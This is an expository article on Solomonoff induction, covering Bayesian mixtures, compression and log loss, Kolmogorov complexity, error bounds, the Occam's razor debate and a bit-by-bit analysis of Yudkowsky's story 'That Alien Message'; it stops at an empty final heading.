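# Solomonoff Induction: How Much Can Be Predicted from Little Data, and by Whom

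## Prediction, compression and the weighing of hypotheses

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical rule for predicting how a sequence of observations will continue. It treats every computer program that could have produced the observations as a possible explanation, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and adjusts the weights as data come in. Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently had the same underlying idea, measuring simplicity by the length of a program, in the same decade. No computer can carry out the rule exactly, but it matters to epistemology and the theory of computation because it exploits any regularity that a program can express. This makes it a natural candidate for the limit of what anyone could learn from a given body of data.

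The rule combines two old pieces of advice. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) trace one to Epicurus, who held that we should keep every theory consistent with the evidence, and the other to William of Ockham, who favoured the simplest. They illustrate the problem with Epicurus's advice with a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has set the watch forward as a joke. Someone who believed all of these explanations equally would have no use for a watch. Discarding all but the simplest is rash too, since watches do run slow. The rule therefore keeps all the explanations but gives the simpler ones more weight.

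### Weighing two hypotheses

Suppose bits arrive one at a time, and before each one a predictor must state the probability that it will be a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification, regression and most questions about the future fit this form once the observations are written as a string. A hypothesis here is anything that assigns a probability to every string of bits. "These are tosses of a fair coin" assigns 2^-n to each string of n bits. "Repeat 01 forever" assigns probability 1 to every string that follows the pattern 0101... from the start, and 0 to all others.

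A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses and a positive weight for each, the prior, which stands for the degree of belief in that hypothesis before any data. Bayes' rule gives the weight after the data:

new weight of H = (prior of H × probability of the data under H) / (the same product, summed over all hypotheses)

To predict the next bit, the predictor averages the predictions of all the hypotheses, using their current weights, so it never has to choose a single hypothesis. Such an average is called a Bayesian mixture.

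Take a list of only two hypotheses. The fair coin has prior weight 2^-1 and "repeat 01" has 2^-6, as if the coin took a 1-bit program to specify and the pattern a 6-bit one. (The weights do not add up to 1, but the division in Bayes' rule takes care of that.) Now the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on come in. Each of them leaves the pattern's product at 2^-6, because the pattern gave that bit probability 1, and halves the coin's product. After n matching bits the odds in favour of the pattern are therefore

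2^-6 / (2^-1 × 2^-n) = 2^(n-5)

| Matching bits so far | Odds, pattern to coin | Mixture's probability for the bit that continues the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 32 | 0.515 |
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 32 to 1 | 0.985 |
| 15 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.9995 |

After five bits, the two hypotheses have equal weight. The pattern gives the next bit probability 1 and the coin gives it 0.5, so the average is 0.75. After fifteen bits, the pattern has 1,024 times the weight of the coin, and the weighted average is (1,024 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 1,025, or about 0.9995.

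The break-even point is five bits because the two descriptions differ in length by five bits. Any deterministic pattern that takes k more bits to specify than the coin becomes as probable as the coin after k matching bits, and each further matching bit doubles the odds in its favor. A rule that can be specified in a few bits therefore needs only a few bits of evidence to catch up, even if it governs an infinite sequence.

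Suppose instead that the sixteenth bit breaks the pattern. The mixture had given that bit a probability of 1 in 2,050. The pattern's weight falls to zero, and from then on the mixture makes the same predictions as the coin hypothesis.

The obvious weakness is that the mixture can only learn patterns on its list of hypotheses. If the source repeats 011, the third bit eliminates "repeat 01", and the mixture gives every later bit a probability of one half, even though any human reader can see what comes next. A longer list helps, but the weights have to sum to 1, so each added hypothesis takes weight from the others, and the mixture learns more slowly at first if the true source has less weight. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the choice of prior stops mattering in the long run, provided that the true source has some weight, but can matter a good deal in the short run, which is the relevant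 case when there is little data.

### Why a good predictor is a good compressor

We can compare predictors by their log loss, which is -log2(p) when a predictor gave probability p to the bit that occurred. The loss is 0 if the predictor was certain and correct, 1 if p was one half, 10 if p was 1 in 1,024, and infinite if p was zero. The probability a predictor gives to a sequence is the product of the probabilities it gives to successive bits, so its loss on the sequence is the sum of its losses on those bits.

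Log loss is measured in bits, the same unit used for the size of a file. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, give a small code for four messages, with codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. The code is prefix-free, meaning that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can read 0111100 from left to right in only one way, as messages 1, 4, 2, 1. By the Kraft inequality, a prefix-free code with codewords of lengths l1, l2 and so on exists exactly when the sum of the terms 2^-l is at most 1. Probabilities have the same limit, since they can't sum to more than 1. If the four messages have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, each codeword has length -log2(p), and a message takes 1.75 bits on average, against 2 bits for a code that gives all four the same length. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, proved that the average length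 of such a code cannot fall below the entropy of the source, which is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over its possible messages. Here the entropy is also 1.75 bits, so no prefix-free code has a shorter average length.

A bit with probability 0.9995 should take less than a thousandth of a bit to encode, but every codeword is at least one bit long. Arithmetic coding, described in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026), solves this by encoding the whole string at once. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and splits it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1. It keeps the part for the bit that occurred, splits that part using the probabilities for the next bit, and repeats until the string ends. The width of the final interval is the product of the probabilities given to the bits that occurred, which is the probability the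 predictor gave to the whole string. A binary fraction that identifies an interval of width p needs about log2(1/p) bits, plus a small constant. The decoder runs the same predictor, makes the same splits, and recovers each bit by checking which part contains the fraction.

Total log loss is thus the length of the compressed data, to within a bit or two. In the worked example, the mixture's total loss on fifteen bits of the pattern is 5.04 bits, and an endless continuation would add less than a hundredth of a bit. The coin alone has a loss of 15 bits. If the sixteenth bit breaks the pattern, the mixture's total rises to 16.04 bits and the coin's to 16, so including the pattern in the mixture adds only 0.04 bits of loss.

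This is an instance of a general property, dominance. A mixture gives every string at least w times the probability that a hypothesis of weight w gives it, since the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis on the list by at most log2(1/w), however long the data run. (After rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the pattern has weight 1/33, and log2(33) is the 5.04.)

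We can also go from compression back to prediction. If we give each string a weight of 2 to the power of minus its code length and rescale the weights to sum to 1, we get a probability distribution. A better code gives a better distribution. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. Goldberg and colleagues show that it equals the expected extra code length, apart from rounding. For example, if a source emits 1s three quarters of the time, a predictor that always answers one half has an expected extra log loss of about 0.19 bits per symbol, and a compressor built on that predictor uses about that many extra bits per symbol.

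### Programs as hypotheses

Any list of hypotheses drawn up by hand will leave some out. The list of all programs does not depend on anyone's foresight, because a program can follow any rule that someone can state exactly. Some programs print a fixed sequence. Others compute a probability for each next bit, so they can represent random sources such as the coin.

To compare programs by length, we need a single machine that can run them all. A universal machine can run any program another computer can run, given a suitable translation; an ordinary laptop would qualify if its memory could grow without limit. It also helps if the programs are prefix-free, meaning that no valid program is the beginning of another. The Kraft inequality then applies to programs as it did to codewords, so the weights 2^-length sum to at most 1 over the infinitely many programs. These weights can serve as a prior,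 and Solomonoff's predictor is the mixture over all programs with these weights.

The same set-up gives a measure of complexity for a single string. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Rathmanner and Hutter compare one thousand 9s in a row with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, but the shortest program for the random number is one that contains the number itself, which takes about 3,300 bits. The digits of π look random, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

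Most strings are incompressible because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) show in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that less than a fraction 2^-k of all n-bit strings have a complexity below n - k. Among strings of 1,000 bits, for example, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than 10 bits. Coin tosses are therefore unlikely to produce a string with a short program.

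Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine, but K on two machines differs by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. This is because, if one language has a compiler for another, any program in the second language becomes a program in the first when prefixed with the compiler. *Information vs Dimension* (2024) states this invariance theorem for prefix-free machines. The constant may be larger than everything else in the calculation for a string of twenty bits, though it hardly matters for a string of a million.

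A second theorem connects K with Shannon's entropy. When a source has a computable distribution, the average Kolmogorov complexity of its outputs equals its entropy, up to a constant that depends on the source. On average, the shortest program therefore compresses the output about as well as a code designed by someone who knew the distribution. The constant can be large, however. Grünwald and Vitányi note that a source with only two possible messages has at most 1 bit of entropy, even if both messages are as complex as we like.

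However, no program can compute K. Suppose one could. Then a program could go through the numbers in order and print the first whose complexity is at least m. Its length would be a fixed number of bits plus roughly 2 log2(m) bits to describe m, which for large m is far less than m. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than m bits can print that number. A computer can approach K from above by running more and more programs and noting each time a shorter one prints the string, but it has no general way to tell when it has found the shortest.

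### Dependence that correlation misses

Past data help a predictor only where there is statistical dependence. Two quantities X and Y are dependent when learning the value of X changes the probabilities for Y. Mutual information measures how much:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X)

Here H(Y) is the entropy of Y, and H(Y|X) is the entropy that Y still has, on average, when X is known. The difference is the number of bits that knowing X saves in coding Y, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. *On Empirical Entropy* (2011) notes that this quantity is symmetric, so X contains as much information about Y as Y does about X. According to Grünwald and Vitányi, no processing of the data can increase it, so even a clever method can extract at most the information that the observations already contain.

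Correlation is a much cruder measure, and an example with three bits shows how much it can miss. Let X and Y be independent fair coin tosses, and let Z = X xor Y, which is 1 when X and Y differ and 0 when they agree. The four equally likely cases for (X, Y, Z) are 000, 011, 101 and 110. X and Z take the values 00, 01, 11 and 10 once each, so knowing X leaves Z at fifty-fifty, and the same is true of Y and Z. X and Y are therefore each uncorrelated with Z, and each has zero mutual information with it. Yet X and Y together determine Z, so I(X,Y;Z) is 1 bit, which is all the information in Z.

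In a stream where every third bit is the xor of the two random bits before it, an analyst who compared bits only in pairs would find no pattern, however much data she had. But a short program can express the rule. It gives each correct block of three bits a probability of 1/4, while a fair-coin program gives it 1/8, so the odds in favour of the rule double with every block. If the rule's program is 20 bits longer than the coin's, the two become equally probable after 20 blocks, or 60 bits of data.

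Sixty bits is not much, and a mixture that contained the right program would need no hint about where to look. But it would have to run that program along with a vast number of others. Limiting the running time does not remove the difficulty. Goldberg and colleagues discuss time-bounded complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a given number of steps. Complexity theorists believe that even deciding whether a short program of this kind exists is infeasible in general. How much, then, can a predictor learn from a few observations if it considers every computable pattern, and how much of that can a predictor with limited computing power learn?

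## Solomonoff's predictor and its error bound

Solomonoff's predictor considers every computable pattern. If the shortest program for the source of the data is K bits long, the predictor's total log loss is at most about K bits more than that of someone who knew the source, even if the data never end.

Solomonoff began with the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to derive from logic alone a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. In his 1964 paper, Solomonoff restated the problem in terms of strings of symbols and asked how a universal machine might come to print them. He proposed several versions of the predictor, but his presentation was not fully rigorous (Sterkenburg, 2026, *Solomonoff Induction*). Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, supplied the missing framework in 1970 and 1971. In 1978 Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the true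 probabilities.

### Coin flips as programs

The definition needs a universal machine that reads its program one bit at a time and writes its output one bit at a time, without going back to change what it has written. Such a machine can start printing before it has read the whole program, and it can print forever. A program counts as an explanation of the string x if its output begins with x, whatever comes afterwards. It is minimal if removing any bits from its end would leave it unable to print all of x. The universal predictor gives x the probability

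M(x) = the sum of 2^-length(p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

Rathmanner and Hutter also describe this quantity in terms of chance. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x when the machine reads fair coin flips instead of a program that somebody wrote. Ten flips spell out any given 10-bit program with probability 2^-10, so short programs come up more often than long ones. To predict the next bit after x, we compare the strings that extend it:

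probability that b comes next = M(x followed by b) / M(x)

Suppose that x is 0101 and that only three minimal programs print it. (A real universal machine has infinitely many.) A 6-bit program repeats 01 forever, an 8-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s, and a 7-bit program prints 0101 and then runs forever without printing anything more. Their weights are 4/256, 1/256 and 2/256, so M(0101) is 7/256. The first program prints 0 next, so 0 has probability 4/7, and the second prints 1 next, so 1 has probability 1/7. The remaining 2/7 goes to neither bit, because the third program prints nothing more.

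Programs of this last kind make M a semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than 1. Levin's framework keeps them because an algorithm can list all programs but cannot pick out only those that never stop printing. No general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time will print something later. Solomonoff also described a rescaled version, which would give the two bits in the example probabilities of 4/5 and 1/5. Some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the sequence ends. Sterkenburg finds this hard to reconcile with the claim that a binary sequence can encode any prediction problem, because the sequence could then encode its own ending as well.

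### From dominance to a bound on errors

Let μ be the true source, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes it. M covers random sources as well as fixed patterns, because a program can keep reading coin flips and use them for randomness. The simplest such program copies its input to its output, so it behaves like a fair coin.

Now feed the machine coin flips. With probability 2^-K(μ), the first flips spell out the program for μ. The later flips then drive that program, and its output begins with x with probability μ(x). Other programs may print x too, but they can only add to the total. So for every string x,

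M(x) ≥ 2^-K(μ) × μ(x)

up to a constant factor, which covers the instructions for turning a description of μ into a program that samples from it. This is the dominance property from the previous section, with 2^-K(μ) as the weight of the true source. Taking -log2 of both sides gives

-log2 M(x) ≤ -log2 μ(x) + K(μ)

The left side is the predictor's total log loss on x, and -log2 μ(x) is the loss of a forecaster who knew the source. The predictor's loss exceeds the forecaster's by at most K(μ) bits, plus the constant. This holds for every string, even an unlikely one. Averaged over the strings the source produces, the difference between the two losses is the KL divergence between μ and M over the whole sequence, so the divergence has the same bound.

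Log losses add up bit by bit, so by the chain rule for KL divergence, this total over n bits is the sum of the expected divergences between the two forecasts at each step. None of these terms is negative, and their sum never exceeds K(μ) however large n is, so the terms must shrink towards zero as n grows.

To get from bits of loss to errors in the probabilities themselves, we need Pinsker's inequality. Suppose that the next bit is a 1 with true probability p, and the predictor gives it probability q. Then

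KL divergence in bits ≥ (2 / ln 2) × (p - q)^2

A little calculus proves it. In natural logarithms, the divergence is p ln(p/q) + (1-p) ln((1-p)/(1-q)), and its slope as q changes is (q-p) / (q(1-q)). The slope of 2(p-q)^2 is 4(q-p). Since q(1-q) is never more than 1/4, the first slope is always at least as steep as the second. Both quantities are zero at q = p, so the divergence stays at least as large as q moves away from p in either direction. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits. (The probability that M gives to neither bit does no harm here, because moving it to one of the bits could only lower the divergence.)

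The inequality is often quite tight. For example, the previous section's source emits 1s three quarters of the time, and its divergence from a predictor that always assigns probability one half to a 1 is 0.189 bits. This limits the squared error to 0.0654, and the actual error is 0.0625.

Applying the inequality to every prediction and adding up gives the convergence theorem for binary sequences:

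total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ), or about 0.35 × K(μ)

Rathmanner and Hutter state the bound with ln 2 instead of (ln 2)/2 because they count the error on 0 and the error on 1 separately. If the sum of infinitely many squared errors is finite, the errors must tend to zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

### The numbers for a 100-bit source

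Suppose the source is deterministic and a 100-bit program prints its sequence. Someone who knew the program would have no log loss, so the predictor's total log loss is at most about 100 bits. If the predictor always guesses the more probable bit, then whenever it is wrong, the correct bit had a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to the log loss. The predictor therefore makes at most about 100 wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

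Each wrong guess eliminates programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2^-100, the weight of the correct program, so the predictor can make at most 100 wrong guesses. This holds even with infinitely many rival programs, because their combined weight is finite.

No predictor can avoid such mistakes for every source. Suppose a sequence consists of the results of 100 fair coin tosses followed by zeros forever. A program slightly longer than 100 bits can print it, but any predictor gets about 50 of the tosses wrong on average, and its expected log loss on them is at least 100 bits.

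The table gives the limits for sources of three sizes, leaving out the constant. The last column follows from the squared error, because each prediction off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total.

| K(μ) | Wrong guesses, if the source is deterministic | Expected total squared error, any source | Expected number of predictions off by more than 0.1, any source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 20 | 7 | 690 |
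| 100 bits | 100 | 35 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 350 | 35,000 |

These numbers are small for deterministic sources. For random ones, the guarantee is much weaker if we want accurate probabilities. With a 100-bit program, the bound only guarantees accurate probabilities after what may be thousands of observations, although the predictor may do much better than the bound.

A bound on the average error still allows rare cases in which the errors are enormous. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) cites a result that limits how likely such cases are. The result measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the two forecasts' probabilities. The total of these distances exceeds K(μ) × ln 2 by more than c with probability at most e^(-c/2). For c = 20, that is less than 1 in 20,000.

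Hutter also extends the guarantee to decisions. Suppose each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1 that depends on what happens next, as when someone chooses whether to carry an umbrella. One person acts on the true probabilities and another on the predictor's. The square roots of their total expected losses differ by at most √(2 ln 2 × K(μ)), which is about 11.8 for a 100-bit source. If the first person's expected losses total 10,000, the second person's total at most about 12,500, or 25 per cent more. If the first person's total a million, the second person's are at most 2.4 per cent higher.

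### What the bound leaves open

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. Take a sequence of a million zeros followed by the binary digits of π. A short program prints it, so the total number of mistakes is small, but some of them will come right after the switch, when the predictor has been right almost a million times in a row and nothing in that record indicates a change. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that induction presupposes that the future will resemble the past, and that only induction could support this assumption. The theorem does not need the assumption, because a source that changes its behaviour takes more bits to describe and the bound is correspondingly larger.

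Results about individual predictions are harder to obtain. For a sequence of 1s, Rathmanner and Hutter report that the probability of a 0 after n observations is 2^-K(n), up to a constant factor. This probability does not fall steadily as n grows, because some large numbers have short descriptions. The predictor assigns a higher probability to a 0 after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, although both probabilities are tiny. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this by pointing out that round numbers tend to matter more in a world with a lot of structure. They add that people rarely know exactly how many observations they have made, and that averaging over the possible counts would smooth out the peaks.

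A different bound is more useful once the predictor has some data. After n observations, it limits the expected future error in terms of K(μ|x), the complexity of the source given the data x seen so far, plus the complexity of the number n. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate it with a sequence that repeats an image whose shortest description is about a million bits long. Before the predictor has seen any data, the bound allows roughly a million errors. Once it has seen the image, the instruction "copy that again and again" describes the rest of the sequence, so the bound on the remaining errors drops to a small constant. A single observation can therefore greatly lower the bound if it contains most of the information needed to describe the source.

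The theorem also assumes that the source is computable. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a very weak assumption, because every physical system we know of follows rules that a computer could simulate. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about nature, and a hard one to evaluate. Part of the guarantee holds without it, because the inequality for log loss applies to every string, even if μ is not the true source. We can therefore replace μ with any computable forecasting method, and the predictor's total log loss will never exceed that method's by more than the length of the method's program.

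A coin's probability of heads may be an uncomputable number. No program can specify such a bias exactly, but a short one can estimate it from the tosses so far. Laplace's rule, for example, gives heads a probability of (h+1)/(n+2) after h heads in n tosses. Unless the bias is extreme, the rule's expected total log loss over n tosses is roughly half of log2(n) bits higher than that of someone who knew the bias, or about 10 bits higher after a million tosses. The universal predictor's total log loss exceeds that of Laplace's rule by at most a constant, so it also learns the bias. This guarantee is useful only if some computable method predicts the data well.

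So far we have ignored the constant. Hutter assumes that constants are of reasonable size, and counts a length of 100 as reasonable, maybe even 2^30, but not 2^500. A constant of 2^30 bits would make the numbers in the table irrelevant. The constant's size depends on the choice of universal machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) lists this dependence as one of the theory's two well-known problems, the other being that nobody can compute M.

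### Does the theorem justify Occam's razor?

Scientists prefer simple theories, but it is less clear why simple theories should be more likely to be true. Some people think the convergence theorem supplies the reason. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, sets out their argument. Solomonoff's predictors prefer simplicity, in the sense that they favour strings with short descriptions, and they converge to the truth for every computable source. Proponents conclude that predictors that prefer simplicity are reliable.

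Sterkenburg objects that the proof makes no use of simplicity. The derivation above requires only that the true source have some positive weight w, and the total excess loss is then at most log2(1/w). Suppose we list all the hypotheses in order of program length, move a thousand very long ones to the front, and assign weights that decrease down the list. The resulting predictor initially gives certain complicated explanations more weight than simple ones. Yet it has the same kind of bound, with log2(1/w) in place of K(μ), and it converges just as surely. Sterkenburg concludes that the theorem shows only that a predictor built on the assumption that the source is computable will succeed if that assumption is true. Any Bayesian mixture has the same guarantee when the true source is on its list of hypotheses.

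Five years before this critique, Rathmanner and Hutter offered a different argument, which does not depend on convergence. They begin by treating all programs of some large length L as equally likely, in the spirit of Epicurus. If the machine needs only the first 10 bits of a program to print x, the remaining L - 10 bits can be anything, so 2^(L-10) of the 2^L programs start with those 10 bits and print x, a share of 2^-10. A 20-bit explanation gets a share of only 2^-20. Short explanations get more weight because there are more ways to complete them, so Occam's razor seems to follow from treating all programs of the same length as equally likely.

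*A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) makes a related argument about universes. It assumes a multiverse that contains every computable universe, along with a rule for how likely we are to find ourselves in each part of it. It follows that the simplest theory consistent with our observations is most likely to predict correctly. The paper maintains that the starting assumption is not itself biased towards simple theories.

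The counting argument is only as neutral as its assumption that bit strings of equal length are equally likely. Sterkenburg points to a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter proved in 2013. The predictors we get by feeding coin flips to universal machines are exactly the ones we get by mixing all the hypotheses in Levin's class under some computable set of weights. These include the weights that favoured a thousand long hypotheses. Those hypotheses have short programs on a suitably chosen machine, so by that machine's standard the scrambled predictor also follows Occam's razor. Replacing the fair coin with a biased one gives the same class of predictors. If almost any preference counts as a preference for simplicity on some machine, the theory gives us no reason to favour what we ordinarily call simple.

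Defenders of the universal prior can still cite the size of its bound. Rathmanner and Hutter claim that any other reasonable prior gives bounds that are about the same or weaker. This is because a computable set of weights gives each hypothesis a codeword of about log2(1/w) bits, where w is the hypothesis's weight. A program can use that code, so K(μ) is at most log2(1/w) plus the length of a program for the weights. If that program is 50 bits long, the universal prior's bound can be at most about 50 bits worse than the bound for those weights, whichever source is the true one. This is an advantage when we don't know which weights to choose, but only up to a constant. Switching to another universal machine also changes the bound by a constant, so we can't use this advantage to decide which of two machines gives the better measure of simplicity.

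A very weak version of Occam's razor follows from arithmetic. The weights sum to at most 1, so fewer than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight above 1/1,000. But for any given length, infinitely many hypotheses have longer programs. Every prior must therefore give almost all complicated hypotheses very little weight. The arithmetic does not determine which complicated hypotheses to neglect, or whether a particular simple hypothesis deserves more weight than a particular complicated one.

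*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) discusses both sides of the philosophical question and describes it as unsettled. On the narrower matter of the convergence theorem, Sterkenburg seems to be right that the result follows from dominance, which many priors that nobody would call simple also have. With little data, however, it matters a lot whether the true source has a weight of 2^-20 or 2^-2,000, and a preference for short programs will help if the sources we meet have short programs in the language we use. Whether they do is an empirical question. Rathmanner and Hutter mention as evidence that fractal compressors, which look for simple recursive patterns in images, work particularly well on pictures of natural scenery.

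## A message in flickering stars: finding structure in an unknown bit stream

The convergence theorem limits the errors of a predictor that considers every program, but it doesn't show how anyone would get from raw bits to a theory of their source. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story with an essay in the middle, works through such a case on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common than on ours. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People record the changes as a string of bits. They know nothing about the format, the subject or the sender.

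### Finding the grid

The first clue is repetition. When the analysts lay the second 32 bits under the first 32, only 7 positions differ. With fair coin tosses about 16 would differ, and the chance of 7 or fewer is the number of ways to choose at most 7 positions out of 32, divided by 2^32:

4,514,873 / 4,294,967,296, or about 1 in 950

The third group differs from the second in 9 positions, and fair coins would give 9 or fewer differences about 1 time in 100. The two comparisons are independent for fair coins, so the chance of both results is about 1 in 95,000.

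This overstates the evidence. Analysts who don't know the group length will try many lengths. If they try fifty, and each has a 1 in 950 chance of matching this well by luck, there is a 5 per cent chance that at least one will. Also, 12 of the first 16 bits are bright. If three quarters of all the bits are bright, two unrelated bits differ only 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 of the time instead of half, and 7 or fewer differences in 32 occur about once in 21 tries. The characters conclude from the first 96 bits that nobody has compressed the message efficiently. That seems fair, since an excess of bright bits is also a redundancy, but 96 bits are weak evidence for groups of 32.

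More data soon settle the question. Suppose each bit differs from the one 32 places earlier with probability 7/32. Given the earlier bit, the entropy of the new one is

(7/32) × log2(32/7) + (25/32) × log2(32/25), or about 0.76 bits

A predictor that uses only this rule saves 0.24 bits on every bit, or 7.7 bits on every group of 32. Even if the rule takes 100 bits more to specify than a fair coin, it catches up after 13 comparisons, less than eight minutes into the message. The stars stop after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half, and by then the rule has saved about a million bits. (A code that used only the excess of bright bits would capture some of the same saving.)

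Certain 8-bit pieces also recur, but only at positions that divide each group into four equal parts, so a group looks like four numbers. After nearly five hours, at bit 16,385, the message begins to repeat itself approximately. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the groups seem to form rows of 512. One can find such a width without any idea of the content by comparing each group with the group d places later, for every d, and looking for dips in the average number of differences. Here the average dips at 1 and again at 512, so each group resembles the ones beside and below it in the grid, as in a picture.

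Researchers have automated this step. In 1974 the Arecibo radio telescope broadcast a 1,679-bit picture towards the stars. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) describes a complexity score that identifies this message's correct row width without relying on examples of images or familiar shapes. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) also compares the information content of a signal under different partitions. The information content varies widely between partitions if the signal has structure, but little if the bits are random.

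### From a picture to a moving scene

At this point most people in the story think they have a picture with four primary colours, but the two directions of the grid aren't alike. The first cell differs from its right-hand neighbour in 7 bits and from the cell below it in 6. But on average across the whole grid, cells are more like their neighbours in the same row than their neighbours in the same column. In a picture on a symmetrical grid, the difference between two cells should depend only on the distance between them, √(h² + v²), where h and v are the horizontal and vertical separations.

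The asymmetry alone is weak evidence of anything exotic. Landscape photographs would show it too, because land and sky form horizontal bands. Yudkowsky has his physicists consider much stranger possibilities, and after years of work two theories survive. In one, the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. In the other, it is the starting state of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change step by step according to a fixed local rule. Yudkowsky doesn't say which features of the data led to the five dimensions, so readers can't check that step as they can check the earlier ones, by counting bits.

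The characters test their theories by occasionally showing the first 32 rows to talented students who have never seen the data and asking them to predict the other 224. The students get 524,288 bits and have to predict 3.7 million. Everyone distrusts elaborate models fitted to all 256 rows. A Bayesian mixture would not need this precaution, since longer programs start with smaller weights. But people rarely know how many bits their theory would take to write down, and predicting data the theorist hasn't seen is a reasonable substitute for weighting theories by length.

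Ten years later a second grid arrives. Its first 128 bits, or four cells, make clear that it fits small movements of the objects in the five-dimensional scene and doesn't look like the next state of any leading automaton. Four cells can be enough to decide between two theories. If one predicts each bit correctly nine times in ten and the other can only guess, each bit adds on average 0.53 bits of evidence, and 128 bits shift the odds by a factor of about 2^68.

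Two grids show how far each object has moved, but not whether it is speeding up. If an object is at position 0 in the first grid and 3 in the second, steady motion would take it to 6 in the third. If it is at 8 instead, its step has grown from 3 to 5, and the physicists have their first measurement of acceleration. The third grid forces a major revision of their theory. The fourth shows that acceleration itself does not change in a way that matters, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they predicted.

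### Three limits on inference

Yudkowsky accepts that finite data limit what anyone can infer, and he states three limits. One is that an additional bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. To see why, suppose every hypothesis predicts the next bit with certainty, and those predicting a 1 hold a share p of the total weight. With probability p the bit is a 1, which eliminates a share 1 - p. With probability 1 - p it is a 0, which eliminates a share p. The expected loss is

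p(1 - p) + (1 - p)p = 2p(1 - p)

which is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. A lucky bit can do much better. If only a thousandth of the weight is on 1 and a 1 arrives, it eliminates 99.9 per cent, but this happens so rarely that the average is 0.2 per cent. Hypotheses that give only probabilities lose weight without disappearing. For them the equivalent limit is that a bit of data supplies, on average, at most one bit of information.

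This limit is very high. Twenty-two bits could be enough to pick one hypothesis out of four million equally likely ones, and the first grid alone has more than four million bits. If the laws of the scene take a few thousand bits to state, the limit doesn't prevent anyone from finding them. This is Yudkowsky's main argument. He thinks people hear that a quantity is bounded and assume the bound is a familiar size. His counterexample is a supernova, whose power output is bounded but far too great for a fire-resistant suit to protect anyone.

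Another of his limits is that a redundant message conveys no more information than its compressed version. This is true, because anyone who has the code can recover each from the other. The 32-place rule saves a million bits, so the first grid could convey at most about 3.2 million bits rather than 4.2 million. But redundancy helps a reader who has limited computing power and doesn't have the code, because it leaves patterns to start from. A perfectly compressed message would have looked like coin tosses, and the analysts would have found neither the groups nor the rows.

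The remaining limit is that a bit gives no information about a yes-or-no quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation. Zero correlation means that the chance of both being 1 is the product of their separate chances. This also fixes the chances of the other three combinations, so the two are independent. A quantity with more than two values can have zero correlation with a bit and still depend on it. For example, suppose that a bit is 1 when a particle moves left or right at speed 1, with equal chances, and 0 when it is at rest. The bit has zero correlation with the particle's velocity but reveals its speed.

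The limit also fails for bits taken together, as the earlier example of the xor of two random bits showed. Comparing pairs of groups, which accounts for most of the progress in the story's first five hours, would miss such a law. Checking larger combinations soon takes a lot of computation, since the first grid contains about 9 trillion pairs of bits and 12 quintillion triples.

### What the story stipulates

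Yudkowsky argues that a civilisation of physicists and cryptographers would still be far below the limit set by Solomonoff induction, and the mathematics supports this. He also makes claims about particular minds, such as that a superintelligence watching a falling apple would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. These claims need separate arguments. A story can't show what a mind with limited computing power would work out, because the author decides which theories are correct and whether anyone thinks of them.

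Yudkowsky also makes the source unusually easy to read. The bits arrive without errors, the groups all have the same length, the number format is regular, and each grid shows the same objects a moment after the previous one. The scene obeys laws simple enough for people to guess. Real sensors add noise, and nobody can compress noise by understanding the scene. If the lowest bit of every 8-bit number were random, 524,288 bits of the first grid would be noise. The readers also have ten years to analyse each half-megabyte image before the next one arrives, and they inherit centuries of mathematics. Yudkowsky mentions that Riemann developed his geometries before Einstein had a use for them.

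Later in the story, psychologists infer from pictures of tentacles handling a rock that the aliens evolved asexually. This is much less convincing than the inference about the grid. Aliens with these tentacles could reproduce in many ways, and more computing power won't distinguish between theories that predict the same pictures.

### A contest with a real file

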